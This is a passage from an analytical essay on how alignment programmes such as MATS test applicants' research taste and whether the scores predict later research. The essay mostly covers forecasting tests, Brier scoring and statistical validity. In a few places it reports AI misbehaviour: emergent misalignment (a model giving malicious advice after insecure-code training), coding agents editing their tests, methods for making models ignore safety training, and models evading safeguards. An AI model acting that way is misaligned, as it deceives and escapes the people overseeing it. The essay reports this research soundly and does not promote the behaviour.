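The high scores suggest that the AI models available in early 2026 could already write top-tier answers. The scores may overstate the models' ability, though, because markers may be more likely to suspect AI when an answer is unusually good, and may have missed clumsy AI-assisted answers. Strong applicants can cheat too. On TASTE, by contrast, Fable 5 agreed with researchers only 60% of the time. Listing plausible hypotheses and putting them in a sensible order is probably much easier for a model than predicting which of two decent proposals experts will prefer. A marking scheme that gives points for each reasonable hypothesis would favour a model even more.

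A ban on language models is hard to enforce when people take the test at home. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* forbids applicants to use them in any part of the application unless a test or form explicitly allows it, and warns that MATS monitors for this and may disqualify applicants who break the rule. Weak enforcement puts honest applicants at a disadvantage, because they compete for places with people who had help.

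A short conversation would be a useful check. The successful autumn applicant had a 25-minute interview with OpenAI's mentor team, meant mainly to assess research taste. The applicant gave a presentation on a paper received the day before and discussed their research interests. AI can help a candidate prepare a presentation, but it helps much less with unexpected questions about it. Interviewing the 55 people in the top tier for 25 minutes each would take about 23 hours of researchers' time, and interviewing all 393 would take about 164. A selector who can't spare 23 hours could have candidates take the written test under supervision instead.

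### How MATS has used the test since

MATS kept a taste test for its autumn 2026 round and gave it a bigger role. In its call for the empirical track, MATS asked for "enough research taste to know which experiments are worth running". One successful applicant had about a week to take the taste test, complete a 90-minute coding assessment and write to mentor teams. MATS didn't tell the applicant their taste score. They scored 435 out of 600 on the coding assessment, which seemed low compared with scores other people had posted online, but were still accepted.

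For the winter 2027 round, MATS describes one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill, and only applicants who advance can apply to particular mentor teams. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. MATS gives no length for the taste test and hasn't said whether it followed its own advice to cut the test to one part.

Giving the test to more people before mentors get involved should show more clearly how scores are distributed among ordinary applicants. But using the scores as a filter will inflate their AUC across all applicants, as it did for the composite, making their accuracy harder to check. MATS could avoid this by letting a small random group of low scorers through and hiding everyone's taste scores from the mentors. In summer 2026, mentors ranked six of the 50 bottom-tier applicants, and a filter would have removed those six before any mentor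 read their applications.

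## Predicting experimental results before seeing them

Almost every test so far relies on somebody's opinion of what a good answer is. Selectors can avoid this by asking candidates to predict the results of completed experiments. They then score the predictions against the actual results, so a candidate who disagrees with every expert in the field can still get full marks.

Such a test should also rank Ben above Ana. Suppose a question says Ana's classifier is 95% accurate and asks how likely its accuracy is to fall below 60% once all the prompts are the same length. Ben, who spotted the length problem, might say 80%, while Ana might say 10%. If accuracy does fall below 60%, Ben scores far better, and he doesn't need to write any code to do so.

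None of the alignment employers discussed earlier lists a prediction exercise among its hiring stages, though some could be using one without saying so. The evidence therefore comes from studies that tested people's or AI models' predictions for other reasons.

### Turning experiments into questions

A selector starts with experiments that are finished but not yet public, including dull ones and failures, because candidates could otherwise do well by always predicting a surprise. Someone then describes each experiment without its result and adds a question with a definite answer, such as whether accuracy fell below 60%. Candidates answer with probabilities, which the selector scores.

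Someone who writes a forecasting question after seeing the result can easily hint at the answer by accident. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. Language models wrote and reviewed the questions using only plans that economists had registered in advance, without seeing the resulting papers. Each question had to specify an intervention, an outcome, a population and a numerical scale. An alignment team that writes down a plan before each experiment could do the same. Some of the questions would be useless, because a writer who doesn't know the result may choose a threshold far from it.

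### Scoring the answers

The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probability a candidate gave and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

*N* is the number of questions, *pᵢ* is the probability given for question *i*, and *yᵢ* is the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The table shows two candidates' answers to three invented questions.

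| Question | Result | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a lie detector trained on a model's English answers also work on its French ones? | Yes | 70% | 95% |
| Does mentioning a reviewer at least halve how often a coding agent edits its tests? | No | 30% | 5% |
| Does removing violent text from the training data make a model refuse fewer harmless requests? | Yes | 40% | 5% |

Carla's score is (0.3² + 0.3² + 0.6²) / 3 = 0.18. Dev's is (0.05² + 0.05² + 0.95²) / 3 = 0.30. Both favored the correct answer on two of the three questions, but Dev was so confident in his one wrong answer that he did worse than someone who answered 50% every time.

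Candidates can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If a candidate believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.27 if they report 95%.

Candidates can also score well just by knowing how often the answer is yes. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built more than 5,000 questions about whether training a model on a particular dataset would, for example, make it more deceptive or more inclined to flatter. The answer was yes for about 22% of their test questions. A candidate who always said no would be right 78% of the time, and one who always answered 22% would get a Brier score of 0.17 without reading any of the questions. A selector should either balance the yes and no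 answers or compare each candidate's score with the score from that strategy.

### Experts comparing research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran a close version of this test on researchers in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Each item gives a research goal and two methods of reaching it, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The test-taker predicts which method did better on most of the benchmarks (standard tests) in a published paper that compared them. The full test set has 1,585 pairs. Students checked the items against the original papers, and the share they found to have wrong answers fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the fourth.

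For a human comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 natural language processing researchers, five for each of five topics, including alignment. About two thirds had published on their topic, and the others had read widely about it. The 25 researchers had written an average of 18.6 papers, though one had written only two. Each got $50 for judging the 6 to 12 pairs on their topic and spent about nine minutes per pair.

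The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. A system that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right on 29, or 64.4%. With only 45 pairs, the 95% intervals are about 35% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 77% for the system, so the system's lead could be partly luck.

Taking the best expert on each topic gives 60.0%, which Wen and colleagues treat as a ceiling for human performance. But they picked those experts after seeing the scores. If five people guessed on nine pairs by flipping coins, the best of them would get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is not evidence that even the best experts could do the task.

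These researchers may still have good taste. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and their system did worse on them than on the full set, where it scored 77%. Both methods in each pair had also been good enough for somebody to publish or use as a comparison. An experienced researcher's judgment may be most useful for rejecting ideas that never get that far, just as reviewers agree more readily about bad proposals than about the best ones.

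Still, the system's 77% means that the descriptions contain usable information that the experts apparently missed. The experts shared some beliefs, but those beliefs didn't predict the results. Individual experts agreed with the majority on their panel 75.1% of the time. Five people flipping coins would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority, and the gap is too large to be luck. One shared belief may have been that methods with sophisticated mathematics work better, since Wen and colleagues found that complicated but ineffective methods often misled people.

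The system may have learned something different from taste. The same language model scored about 51% before training on past results, and training it to reason its way to an answer didn't help. The system probably learned which kinds of method tend to win in published papers. On 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, it got 21 right (63.6%), which could still be chance.

A selector can't use items on which established researchers score at chance, because nearly all the differences between candidates would be due to luck. Dropping every item that experts get wrong would remove these items, but it would also bring the experts' shared mistakes back into the answer key.

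Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, suggest a better way to control the difficulty. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and graded each pair's difficulty by the gap between its two results, in standard deviations of all results on that leaderboard. Pairs about one standard deviation apart count as hard, and pairs about three apart count as easy. A selector could start with the easy pairs, and the difficulty grades would depend only on results.

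Mule and colleagues' findings are also a warning about unsupervised tests. They trained a model on such pairs that was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version trained to explain its answers scored 71.35%. The model has eight billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer.

### How much noise limits the scores

Even a perfect judge of experiments can't predict random variation. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated how much this matters by having AI models forecast the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments from 120 runs on four of their tasks. For each forecast, they gave the model the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments in the run with their scores.

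They divided each prediction's error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. If the earlier scores were 3.60, 3.50 and 3.46, the average change was 0.07, so a prediction that missed by 0.035 would get an error of 0.5. They capped each error at 2 so that a few very bad predictions couldn't dominate the average. Always predicting the last score would give an average error of 0.608, and always predicting the best score so far would give 0.561.

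To measure the noise, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. A forecaster who knew the true average result of every experiment would still have had an error of 0.211, about a third of the laziest strategy's error. The lowest achievable error is somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder might carry out the same description.

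The models closed about half the gap between the lazy strategy's error of 0.608 and the noise floor of 0.211. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't ask people to make these forecasts, so nobody knows where a good researcher would fall. A selector who used similar items should compare each candidate's error with both numbers, because a raw error of 0.4 means little without them. Rerunning a sample of the experiments takes computing time, but without it a selector may blame candidates for failing to predict results that would have come out differently in a second run.

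### Alignment results that researchers tried to predict

The best-known alignment case is emergent misalignment. In early 2025, a team including Jan Betley and Owain Evans reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user also made it give malicious advice and say that AI should enslave humans. Before publishing, the team gave researchers who didn't know the results a long list of real findings mixed with plausible invented ones, and asked them to rate how surprising each would be.

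In *On Emergent Misalignment*, thezvi quotes Evans's account that researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's references to Hitler and its hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* mentions a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the result, presumably the one behind Evans's account. Evans calls it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. None of these accounts gives the number of respondents or their ratings, so the survey can't show whether some researchers were much better than others at predicting the result.

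The survey's design is still worth copying. If the team had asked only about the real findings, respondents could have guessed that something odd had happened, because researchers rarely survey their colleagues about unsurprising results. The survey also guarded against hindsight. When the paper came out, some people said the result was obvious, and Evans could point out that researchers hadn't expected it. An interviewer who asks a candidate to explain a famous result lacks this protection, because almost anyone can make a known result sound inevitable.

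In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues study forecasts of an experiment on a different AI risk. The experiment tested whether language models helped 153 novices with laboratory work related to building a virus. Before the results were in, 77 forecasters estimated how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
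|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecaster overall | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, came closest, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, came last. But the groups were small (30 superforecasters and 17 virologists), and the differences weren't statistically significant. All the questions also concerned one trial in which novices did badly, so someone who is pessimistic about everything would have done very well. A selector needs results from many separate experiments to tell insight from a general bias that happened to match the outcome.

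### What 208 academics could predict

A larger social science study shows what well-designed predictions can reveal about the people who make them. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. They tried 18 ways of motivating the workers, changing essentially one paragraph of the instructions each time. They then showed 208 academics the results of three versions and asked them to predict how hard people had worked in the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope didn't look at the full results until they had collected the forecasts.

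The academics' average forecast correlated with the results at 0.77. Because averaging cancels out individual errors, the average was more accurate than 96% of the academics who contributed to it. Across all the groups that DellaVigna and Pope studied, one person's ranking of the 15 versions typically correlated with the true ranking at only about 0.4.

This result is far better than Wen and colleagues', and the design probably explains much of the difference. Each version had about 550 participants, so the results had little noise. Forecasters could infer roughly what scale to use from the three known results, and the versions differed in only one respect at a time, while two machine learning methods can differ in a dozen.

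People's accuracy on one version of the experiment predicted their accuracy on others, while academic rank, citations and experience with the topic didn't. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. The academics had expected highly cited colleagues to do better. DellaVigna and Pope used forecasters' measured accuracy, along with signs of effort and confidence, to pick the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students. This group beat the academics by 15% on predictions that hadn't been used to choose them. A prediction test might therefore help selectors find talented people whose CVs don't stand out.

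The same method improved accuracy much less when DellaVigna and Pope applied it to the academics. Candidates shortlisted for an alignment job are more like those academics than like undergraduates, so the test may not distinguish well between shortlisted candidates.

### How many questions a selector needs

Suppose a candidate can predict yes-or-no results with 60% accuracy, and the answers are evenly balanced. The selector wants at most a 5% chance of crediting a pure guesser with skill, and an 80% chance of recognising the skill of the real forecaster. The number of questions required is

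*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153

The 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. At nine minutes a question, the pace of Wen and colleagues' experts, 153 questions would take about 23 hours. A 30-question test fits into half a day, but a candidate with 60% accuracy would pass it only about 29% of the time.

Comparing two candidates takes more questions, because luck affects both scores. Telling someone with 60% accuracy from someone with 70% takes about 280 questions if their mistakes are unrelated. If both answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, with a correlation of 0.3, it takes about 195. Telling 60% from 65% takes over 1,100 if their mistakes are unrelated.

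Asking for probabilities reduces the number of questions needed because candidates can show which answers they trust. Suppose a candidate has no idea about half the questions and is 70% accurate on the rest, or 60% overall. On a yes-or-no test, their guesses make their knowledge harder to detect. If they instead answer 50% whenever they have no idea, each of those questions adds 0.25 to their Brier total whatever the outcome, so only the other half affect the comparison with guessing. About 37 informed answers are then enough, which takes about 74 questions in total. The reduction is smaller for candidates who can't tell which answers they know.

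Asking candidates to predict a number helps about as much. A yes-or-no question such as "Did accuracy fall?" doesn't distinguish a drop of one point from a drop of forty. If predictions and results both follow a bell curve, 60% accuracy on above-or-below-average questions corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between predicted and actual values. Detecting that correlation takes about 64 numerical predictions. Telling the 60% candidate from the 70% one takes about 100 numerical predictions, instead of 280 yes-or-no ones.

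A selector can save reading time by asking several questions about one experiment, as DellaVigna and Pope did, but the questions aren't independent. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset affected results more than the choice of model or the type of misbehaviour, so someone who misjudges a dataset will probably get several questions about it wrong. If 150 questions come in groups of ten, and the answers within a group correlate at 0.3, they provide only as much information as 150 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 41, independent questions. A day-long test could use perhaps 20 experiments with four numerical predictions each. That would identify strong forecasters and very weak ones, but it wouldn't rank five good finalists.

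### Knowledge, leaks and surprises

A candidate who has read recent papers can seem better at judging experiments than they are. Anyone who remembers the insecure-code result will now expect training on a narrow bad behaviour to cause bad behaviour more widely, and will get credit for foresight that hardly anyone had in 2025. Using unpublished results deals with the simplest case, in which the candidate has already read the answer. Candidates should also report any experiment they recognise; Wen and colleagues excluded three of their 225 answers because the expert had already read about both ideas. A page of background would help outsiders here too, but candidates who know the field will keep some advantage. A selector may not want to remove all of it, since researchers use the same knowledge when they plan experiments.

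Questions also leak, because candidates talk to each other and the experiments eventually become public. Chen and colleagues have released their code and data, so a candidate could practise on the same questions an employer might borrow. Replacing questions at least takes less work than building new TasteVal tasks, because a research team produces results every week. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, took their 1,173 experiments from runs they had needed for another purpose. An employer may hesitate to show outsiders what it is working on, but minor variations on published experiments would reveal little.

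AI help is a harder problem, and how hard depends on the type of question. Chen and colleagues found that leading models were poor at predicting misalignment from training data when they simply read the question, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65. A purpose-built forecaster reached 0.80, so a candidate with such a tool could still cheat. Supervising the test is the safest solution, as it was for the other short tests.

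Another objection is that the most valuable results in alignment are often those nobody expected. A test of ordinary experiments rewards people who expect ordinary results, so a cautious candidate could do well without original ideas. The Brier score does give some credit for taking strange possibilities seriously. Suppose one candidate gives each surprise like emergent misalignment a 2% chance and another gives each a 20% chance. The second candidate scores better if more than 11% of those surprises happen. But a test would need dozens of questions about such unlikely results to show which candidate was right, and few research teams could supply that many.

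Like TasteVal's main tasks, prediction doesn't test how well someone chooses problems. Jaffe and Sherburn reply that prediction helps researchers choose, since someone who can foresee a result doesn't have to use computing time to get it. They also tried making Claude Opus 5.0 think at length between experiments. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early, and was about 1.4 times as efficient as the ordinary version. However, the margin of error includes no improvement, and the model also read more widely, so the predictions may not explain the difference.

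Their argument covers choices within a project much better than choices between projects, which also depend on how much the answers matter. A selector could partly address this by describing five experiments and asking candidates which two they would run and what they would do after each possible result. The forecasts could still be checked against the actual results, but someone would have to judge the choices.

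## Do the scores predict good research later?

A test of taste is useful only if the people who do well on it go on to do better research. Checking this means keeping candidates' scores, waiting a year or two and then measuring their research. MATS has done this with scores from other assessments for several earlier cohorts, but not yet with its taste test. The results are discouraging, but less conclusive than MATS makes them sound.

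### A coding test that predicted admission

The summer 2026 round was MATS's cohort 10. Applicants to cohorts 7, 8 and 9 took the same coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with who got in, and with the average of four ratings that mentors later gave each fellow.

| Cohort | Applicants with scores | Got in | AUC for getting in | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
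|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | −0.11 (57 fellows) |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | −0.18 (70 fellows) |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 0.02 (71 fellows) |

Coding scores predicted admission fairly well, but among fellows they were almost unrelated to mentors' opinions. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.05.

MATS calls this a paradox and recommends giving the test less weight. Part of the explanation is probably that reviewers in these cohorts could see the scores, so the test may have predicted admission largely because they trusted it. The low correlation among fellows is harder to interpret because it excludes the applicants reviewers rejected.

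### How much selection could hide

Suppose a programme admits applicants whose coding scores and research records together impress the reviewers. Anyone admitted with a weak coding score must have an unusually good research record. Admitted weak coders will therefore tend to have better records than admitted strong coders, which can cancel out the research advantage that good coders have among all applicants.

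Cohort 9 is the best one for estimating the size of this effect, because it is the only one of the three for which MATS had data on actual offers. The calculation assumes that reviewers formed one overall impression of each applicant and took the top 117 of 924, and that coding scores, impressions and later performance all follow bell curves. The correlation among fellows is then

*r* = (*ρ* − *kab*) / √((1 − *ka*²)(1 − *kb*²))

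Here *ρ* is the correlation between coding score and later ratings that MATS would have found if it had admitted everyone. The correlation between coding score and the reviewers' impression is *a*, which an AUC of 0.78 implies was about 0.54. The correlation between the impression and later ratings is *b*, and *k* is the share of the variation in impressions that disappears when only the top 12.7% remain, about 0.82.

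Nobody can observe *b*, because MATS has no ratings for people it rejected. A value of 0.5 is generous, given that structured interviews average 0.42. If *b* is 0.5, *kab* is 0.22 and the denominator is 0.78. The observed correlation of 0.02 then corresponds to a *ρ* of 0.02 × 0.78 + 0.22, or about 0.24, so a modestly useful test would have shown almost no correlation.

The same calculation gives a *ρ* of about 0.07 for cohort 7 and zero for cohort 8, so the average across the three cohorts is about 0.11. Even if *b* were 0.7, which would make MATS's reviewers far better than any common selection method, the average would be about 0.19. Selection could therefore have hidden a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

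The corrected correlation depends heavily on which correction is used. The textbook formula assumes that the coding score alone decided who got in, and it would raise cohort 9's correlation only from 0.022 to 0.025.

Reviewers do seem to have let other strengths make up for weak coding. Coding scores were negatively correlated with mentors' ratings of fellows' commitment to the mission in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). It seems more likely that weak programmers needed obvious commitment to get in than that good programmers really care less about AI safety.

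A test also can't predict which people will do best among those who all get the maximum score. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that 40% of the people accepted that winter had a perfect score on a CodeSignal test, compared with 15% of applicants.

### The rest of the application

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses the whole application instead of one test. The data included education, self-reported skills and the coding score, plus, for cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers' grades for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. Together, these features explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in cohort 7 (57 fellows), 34% in cohort 8 (67 fellows) and 26% in cohort 9 (55 fellows).

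MATS summarises these results as "<25%" in every cohort, which is wrong for two of the three. The average is about 23%, so the summary may originally have described the average. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* repeats the "<25%" claim beside the figures that contradict it, and gives smaller samples of 37 and 58 for the first two cohorts.

But the percentages are too high, because MATS judged each model's fit on the same people it had fitted the model to. With enough columns of data and few enough people, even random numbers will seem to explain something. MATS's description suggests that it used five columns for cohort 7 and nine for the others. Random numbers would then seem to explain about 9%, 14% and 17% on average. The standard adjustment lowers MATS's percentages to roughly zero, 23% and 12%.

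The adjusted figures for cohorts 8 and 9 correspond to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.34, which would be respectable for any selection method. Predictions for new applicants would be less accurate, because the best weights differ from one cohort to the next. Still, predictions were better for the two cohorts in which reviewers had graded applications than for the one in which they hadn't. MATS thinks the grade for research independence looks meaningful, and it is probably the part of the application closest to taste. MATS's summary doesn't give the coefficient for this grade, so it is hard to tell how much the grade contributed.

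MATS concludes that selectors can at best hope to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork. The data support the second claim better than the first, because nearly everyone at the bottom of the applicant pool was turned away and there are no ratings to show how they would have done.

MATS also tried a simple version of its 2026 language model grading on old CVs from cohorts 8 and 9. These grades explained about 5% of the variation in mentors' ratings, compared with about 17% for the reviewers' grades from cohort 9. MATS warns that the comparison is unfair to the newer method because MATS reran only part of the grading.

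### An outside check

The five-hour take-home test set by Anthropic and OpenAI's mentor team is a more independent check, because MATS had no part in designing it. MATS reports a correlation of 0.05 between the test results and the composite score (95% interval −0.17 to 0.26). The coding test did slightly better, at 0.15, but that could also be chance.

All 87 people who completed the take-home test had already passed several filters, so range restriction applies here too. Better mathematics grades went, if anything, with lower scores on the test. Someone who scored above the median had a better mathematics grade than someone who scored below it only about 34% of the time. Applicants with weaker engineering may have needed strong mathematics to get that far, which would be the same trade-off as before.

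The take-home test measures research engineering rather than taste. Applicants took it during selection, so its results can't show what they did later.

### What mentors' ratings measure

Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the mission. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor explains 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% of the variation in these ratings in cohorts 6 to 9. If every pair of ratings were equally correlated, those figures would imply pairwise correlations of about 0.47 to 0.59.

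MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general opinion of a fellow influences every rating. That is plausible, but people who are good at one part of research may also be good at others. Telling these explanations apart would require independent ratings of the same fellow by two mentors. MATS may already have some of this data, since it averaged the ratings of fellows who had more than one, but it doesn't report how closely the raters agreed. Without that figure, we can't tell how strongly even a perfect test could correlate with the ratings.

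MATS overstates how similar the ratings are when it says that predicting their average is essentially the same as predicting any one of them. A second factor accounts for another 21% to 23% of the variation, nearly the 25% that each rating would contribute if all four were unrelated. The coding test also correlates differently with commitment than with research execution, which suggests that mentors distinguish between the qualities to some extent.

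None of the four ratings measures taste, which is a larger problem. A fellow who carries out the mentor's plan well can get high marks for execution without making any important choices. A mentor who came up with the project may have seen too few of the fellow's own choices to judge them.

Rocket and colleagues report that mentors did rate taste in an earlier cohort, in winter 2023–24, giving fellows an average of 7.2 out of 10 halfway through the programme. The scale, which fellows also used to rate themselves, had useful descriptions: an 8 meant that a fellow could typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently, and a 5 meant that they noticed when they were stuck but didn't necessarily know where to go next. MATS doesn't seem to have published any comparison of these ratings with the fellows' applications. Asking for the rating again would take mentors perhaps a minute per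 fellow and would provide a relevant outcome to check a taste test against, although the halo effect would probably influence this rating too.

The ratings are also a poor guide to whether selection is improving. In MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 from cohort 6 to cohort 9, while MATS changed how it chose fellows. MATS sees no clear jump in quality, though cohort 9 had the highest average, and 40% of its fellows scored 8 or more, compared with 22% to 33% in the other cohorts. Selection may have improved, or mentors may have become more generous. If mentors mostly compare fellows with others in the same cohort, the average would stay the same however much selection improved.

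### Research plans and publications

Fellows also write a research plan during the programme, which reviewers grade. Fellows must explain in it why a problem matters and what they will do about it, so its grade should reflect taste more than a rating of execution would. In winter 2023–24, alumni reviewers gave up to 20 points for the risk the research addresses, 40 for how the research would reduce that risk and 40 for the planned work.

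MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares the grades with mentors' ratings in three later cohorts. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, and those with later publications were all between −0.04 and 0.08. The grades and mentors' ratings were only weakly correlated even though they assessed the same people in the same programme, so a taste test might predict one well and the other not at all. MATS regards mentors' ratings as the cleaner measure. That may be right, since mentors see far more of a fellow's work, but the low correlations don't establish which measure is less accurate.

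Publications may be more predictable. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, models based on application data predicted who went on to publish with AUCs from 0.72 to 0.78. MATS warns that these figures are probably optimistic because it again tested each model on the people it had used to fit it.

The warning could be much stronger. Cohorts 6 to 9 had samples of 42, 26, 21 and 87 people. If MATS used five columns of data for cohorts 6 and 7 and nine for cohorts 8 and 9, an ordinary model fitted to random numbers would reach AUCs of about 0.70, 0.77, 0.89 and 0.75. The real AUCs were 0.72, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.75, so they are hardly evidence of prediction.

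For cohorts 8 and 9, the reviewers' grade for past publications was the most useful predictor of later publication. This is plausible, since people who have published before know how to do it again. But it is weak evidence of taste, because someone can publish steadily on questions that don't matter. The comparison is also distorted because the cohorts had different amounts of time to publish. Only 14% of cohort 9 had published when the analysis was done, about six months after their fellowship, compared with 62% of the main cohort 6 group after about two years.

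### The 2026 taste test

No published result yet links scores on MATS's 2026 taste test to later performance. The fellowship ended after MATS did its analysis, but MATS doesn't seem to have published a follow-up.

A follow-up of that cohort alone would probably be inconclusive. Mentors ranked 103 people who had taken the test, and not all of them can have joined. If 80 did, and the true correlation between their test scores and their mentors' ratings was 0.2, MATS would have only about a 43% chance of finding a statistically significant result. It would need about 190 fellows to raise that chance to 80%, so it would have to combine cohorts that had taken comparable tests.

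### Citations as a measure of taste

Some researchers use the reaction of a whole field instead of one supervisor's opinion. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and measure impact by expected citations. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had significantly more citations. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper based on the titles and abstracts.

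The best model was right on 82.7% of test pairs. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. The model did equally well on papers published in 2025, after its training data ended.

A selector could easily give candidates the same task, because there are millions of pairs to choose from and the answers don't depend on the selector's opinion. But a candidate can do well by knowing what is popular. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the model picks a paper on a training algorithm partly because the topic is general and likely to stay relevant. Without further training, the model also predicted which papers would get more attention online, with 86.3% accuracy. This may mean that its predictions reflect the quality of the work, but it may equally mean that citations and online attention both depend on fashion.

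Citations would reward some of the wrong things in alignment. A method that makes today's chatbots more obedient will have thousands of potential users, who will cite it if it works. A method for detecting deception in a much more capable system may have no users until somebody builds that system, and if the method matters only then, its author will seem to have poor taste for years. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss delayed impact.

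Citations can also measure the taste of a particular researcher. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *A Measure of Research Taste*, wanted a score that wouldn't reward people for publishing as much as possible. They count the papers that satisfy

citations − number of authors ≥ total number of papers

Suppose a researcher has five papers with four authors each, cited 60, 12, 9, 8 and 2 times. Subtracting the number of authors from each citation count leaves 56, 8, 5, 4 and −2. Three of these are at least 5, the number of papers, so the researcher scores 3. If they then publish a sixth paper that nobody cites, the threshold rises to 6 and their score drops to 2.

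Koltun and Hafner's measure has an advantage over the h-index, the usual measure of this kind, because it discourages padding. Among the leading researchers in four fields, the h-index correlated at 0.87 with the number of papers published, and Koltun and Hafner's measure at only 0.24. But their measure comes far too late to help with hiring junior staff. The score for 2020 covers papers from 2014 to 2018, and a candidate with two papers can't score above 2. The score also depends on how many people work in the field, so a lower score in one field than in another doesn't imply worse taste. The hundredth-ranked computer scientist scored 16 and the hundredth-ranked economist 8.

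### Matching what a field does next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judge ideas by what researchers in a field choose to work on rather than by citations. They gave AI models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that people published in 2026. On average, the proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another.

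A candidate could take a similar test by writing a few proposals now and waiting a year to see whether anyone publishes something like them. Researchers who anticipate where a field is going probably understand it well. But an alignment team often wants someone who notices a problem that nobody else is working on, and that person would score zero on this test.

To address this objection, Zhong and colleagues tested whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities or just weaker. They had 11 reviewers rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. For expected success, the unmatched proposals averaged 47 out of 100, the matched ones 54, and the human papers 71. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched ideas were weaker.

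There is little evidence that the scores predict good research later. Matched and unmatched proposals got almost the same overall ratings, 39 and 38. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings of the six models, which counts directly against matching as a measure of quality. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the AI proposals were written by AI, so their opinion of AI may have influenced their ratings.

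Reviewers from the same field may also give an idea a low score for the same reason that nobody has pursued it.

### Running every experiment

Researchers normally get results only for the experiments they choose to run, so if someone rejects a good idea, there is usually nothing to show that they were wrong. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five experiments at a time. They ranked the five and forecast whether each would pass a threshold they had set. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, so that low-ranked ideas could be checked too.

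Three AI models judged the results. The proposing models' top choices turned out to be the most valuable of the five experiments more often than random picks would have. But Kanke found no evidence that these choices were better than whichever experiment the model had written down first. A selector who saw only the successful top choices would have rated the models' judgment more highly.

Checking forecasts against results can mislead, because a candidate can succeed by predicting very little. Four sets of proposals included the same test of whether a model's own errors do more harm than random ones, and all four results supported the idea. Three of the proposals required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. Across all the sound experiments, two cautious OpenAI models passed 25% of their thresholds and two Anthropic models passed 52%, but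 the OpenAI models had usually set a harder statistical standard. A selector should therefore set the thresholds and use the same ones for every candidate.

This approach favours questions that can be answered quickly. Kanke's experiments had to run within 45 minutes on one GPU, using fairly small models. In alignment, someone could predict every such result correctly and still be wrong about what matters, because a safeguard that works on a small model may fail on one that can recognise and evade it. Somebody also has to decide which results are valuable. Kanke used AI models for this, so that part of the measure is still opinion.

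### The circularity objection

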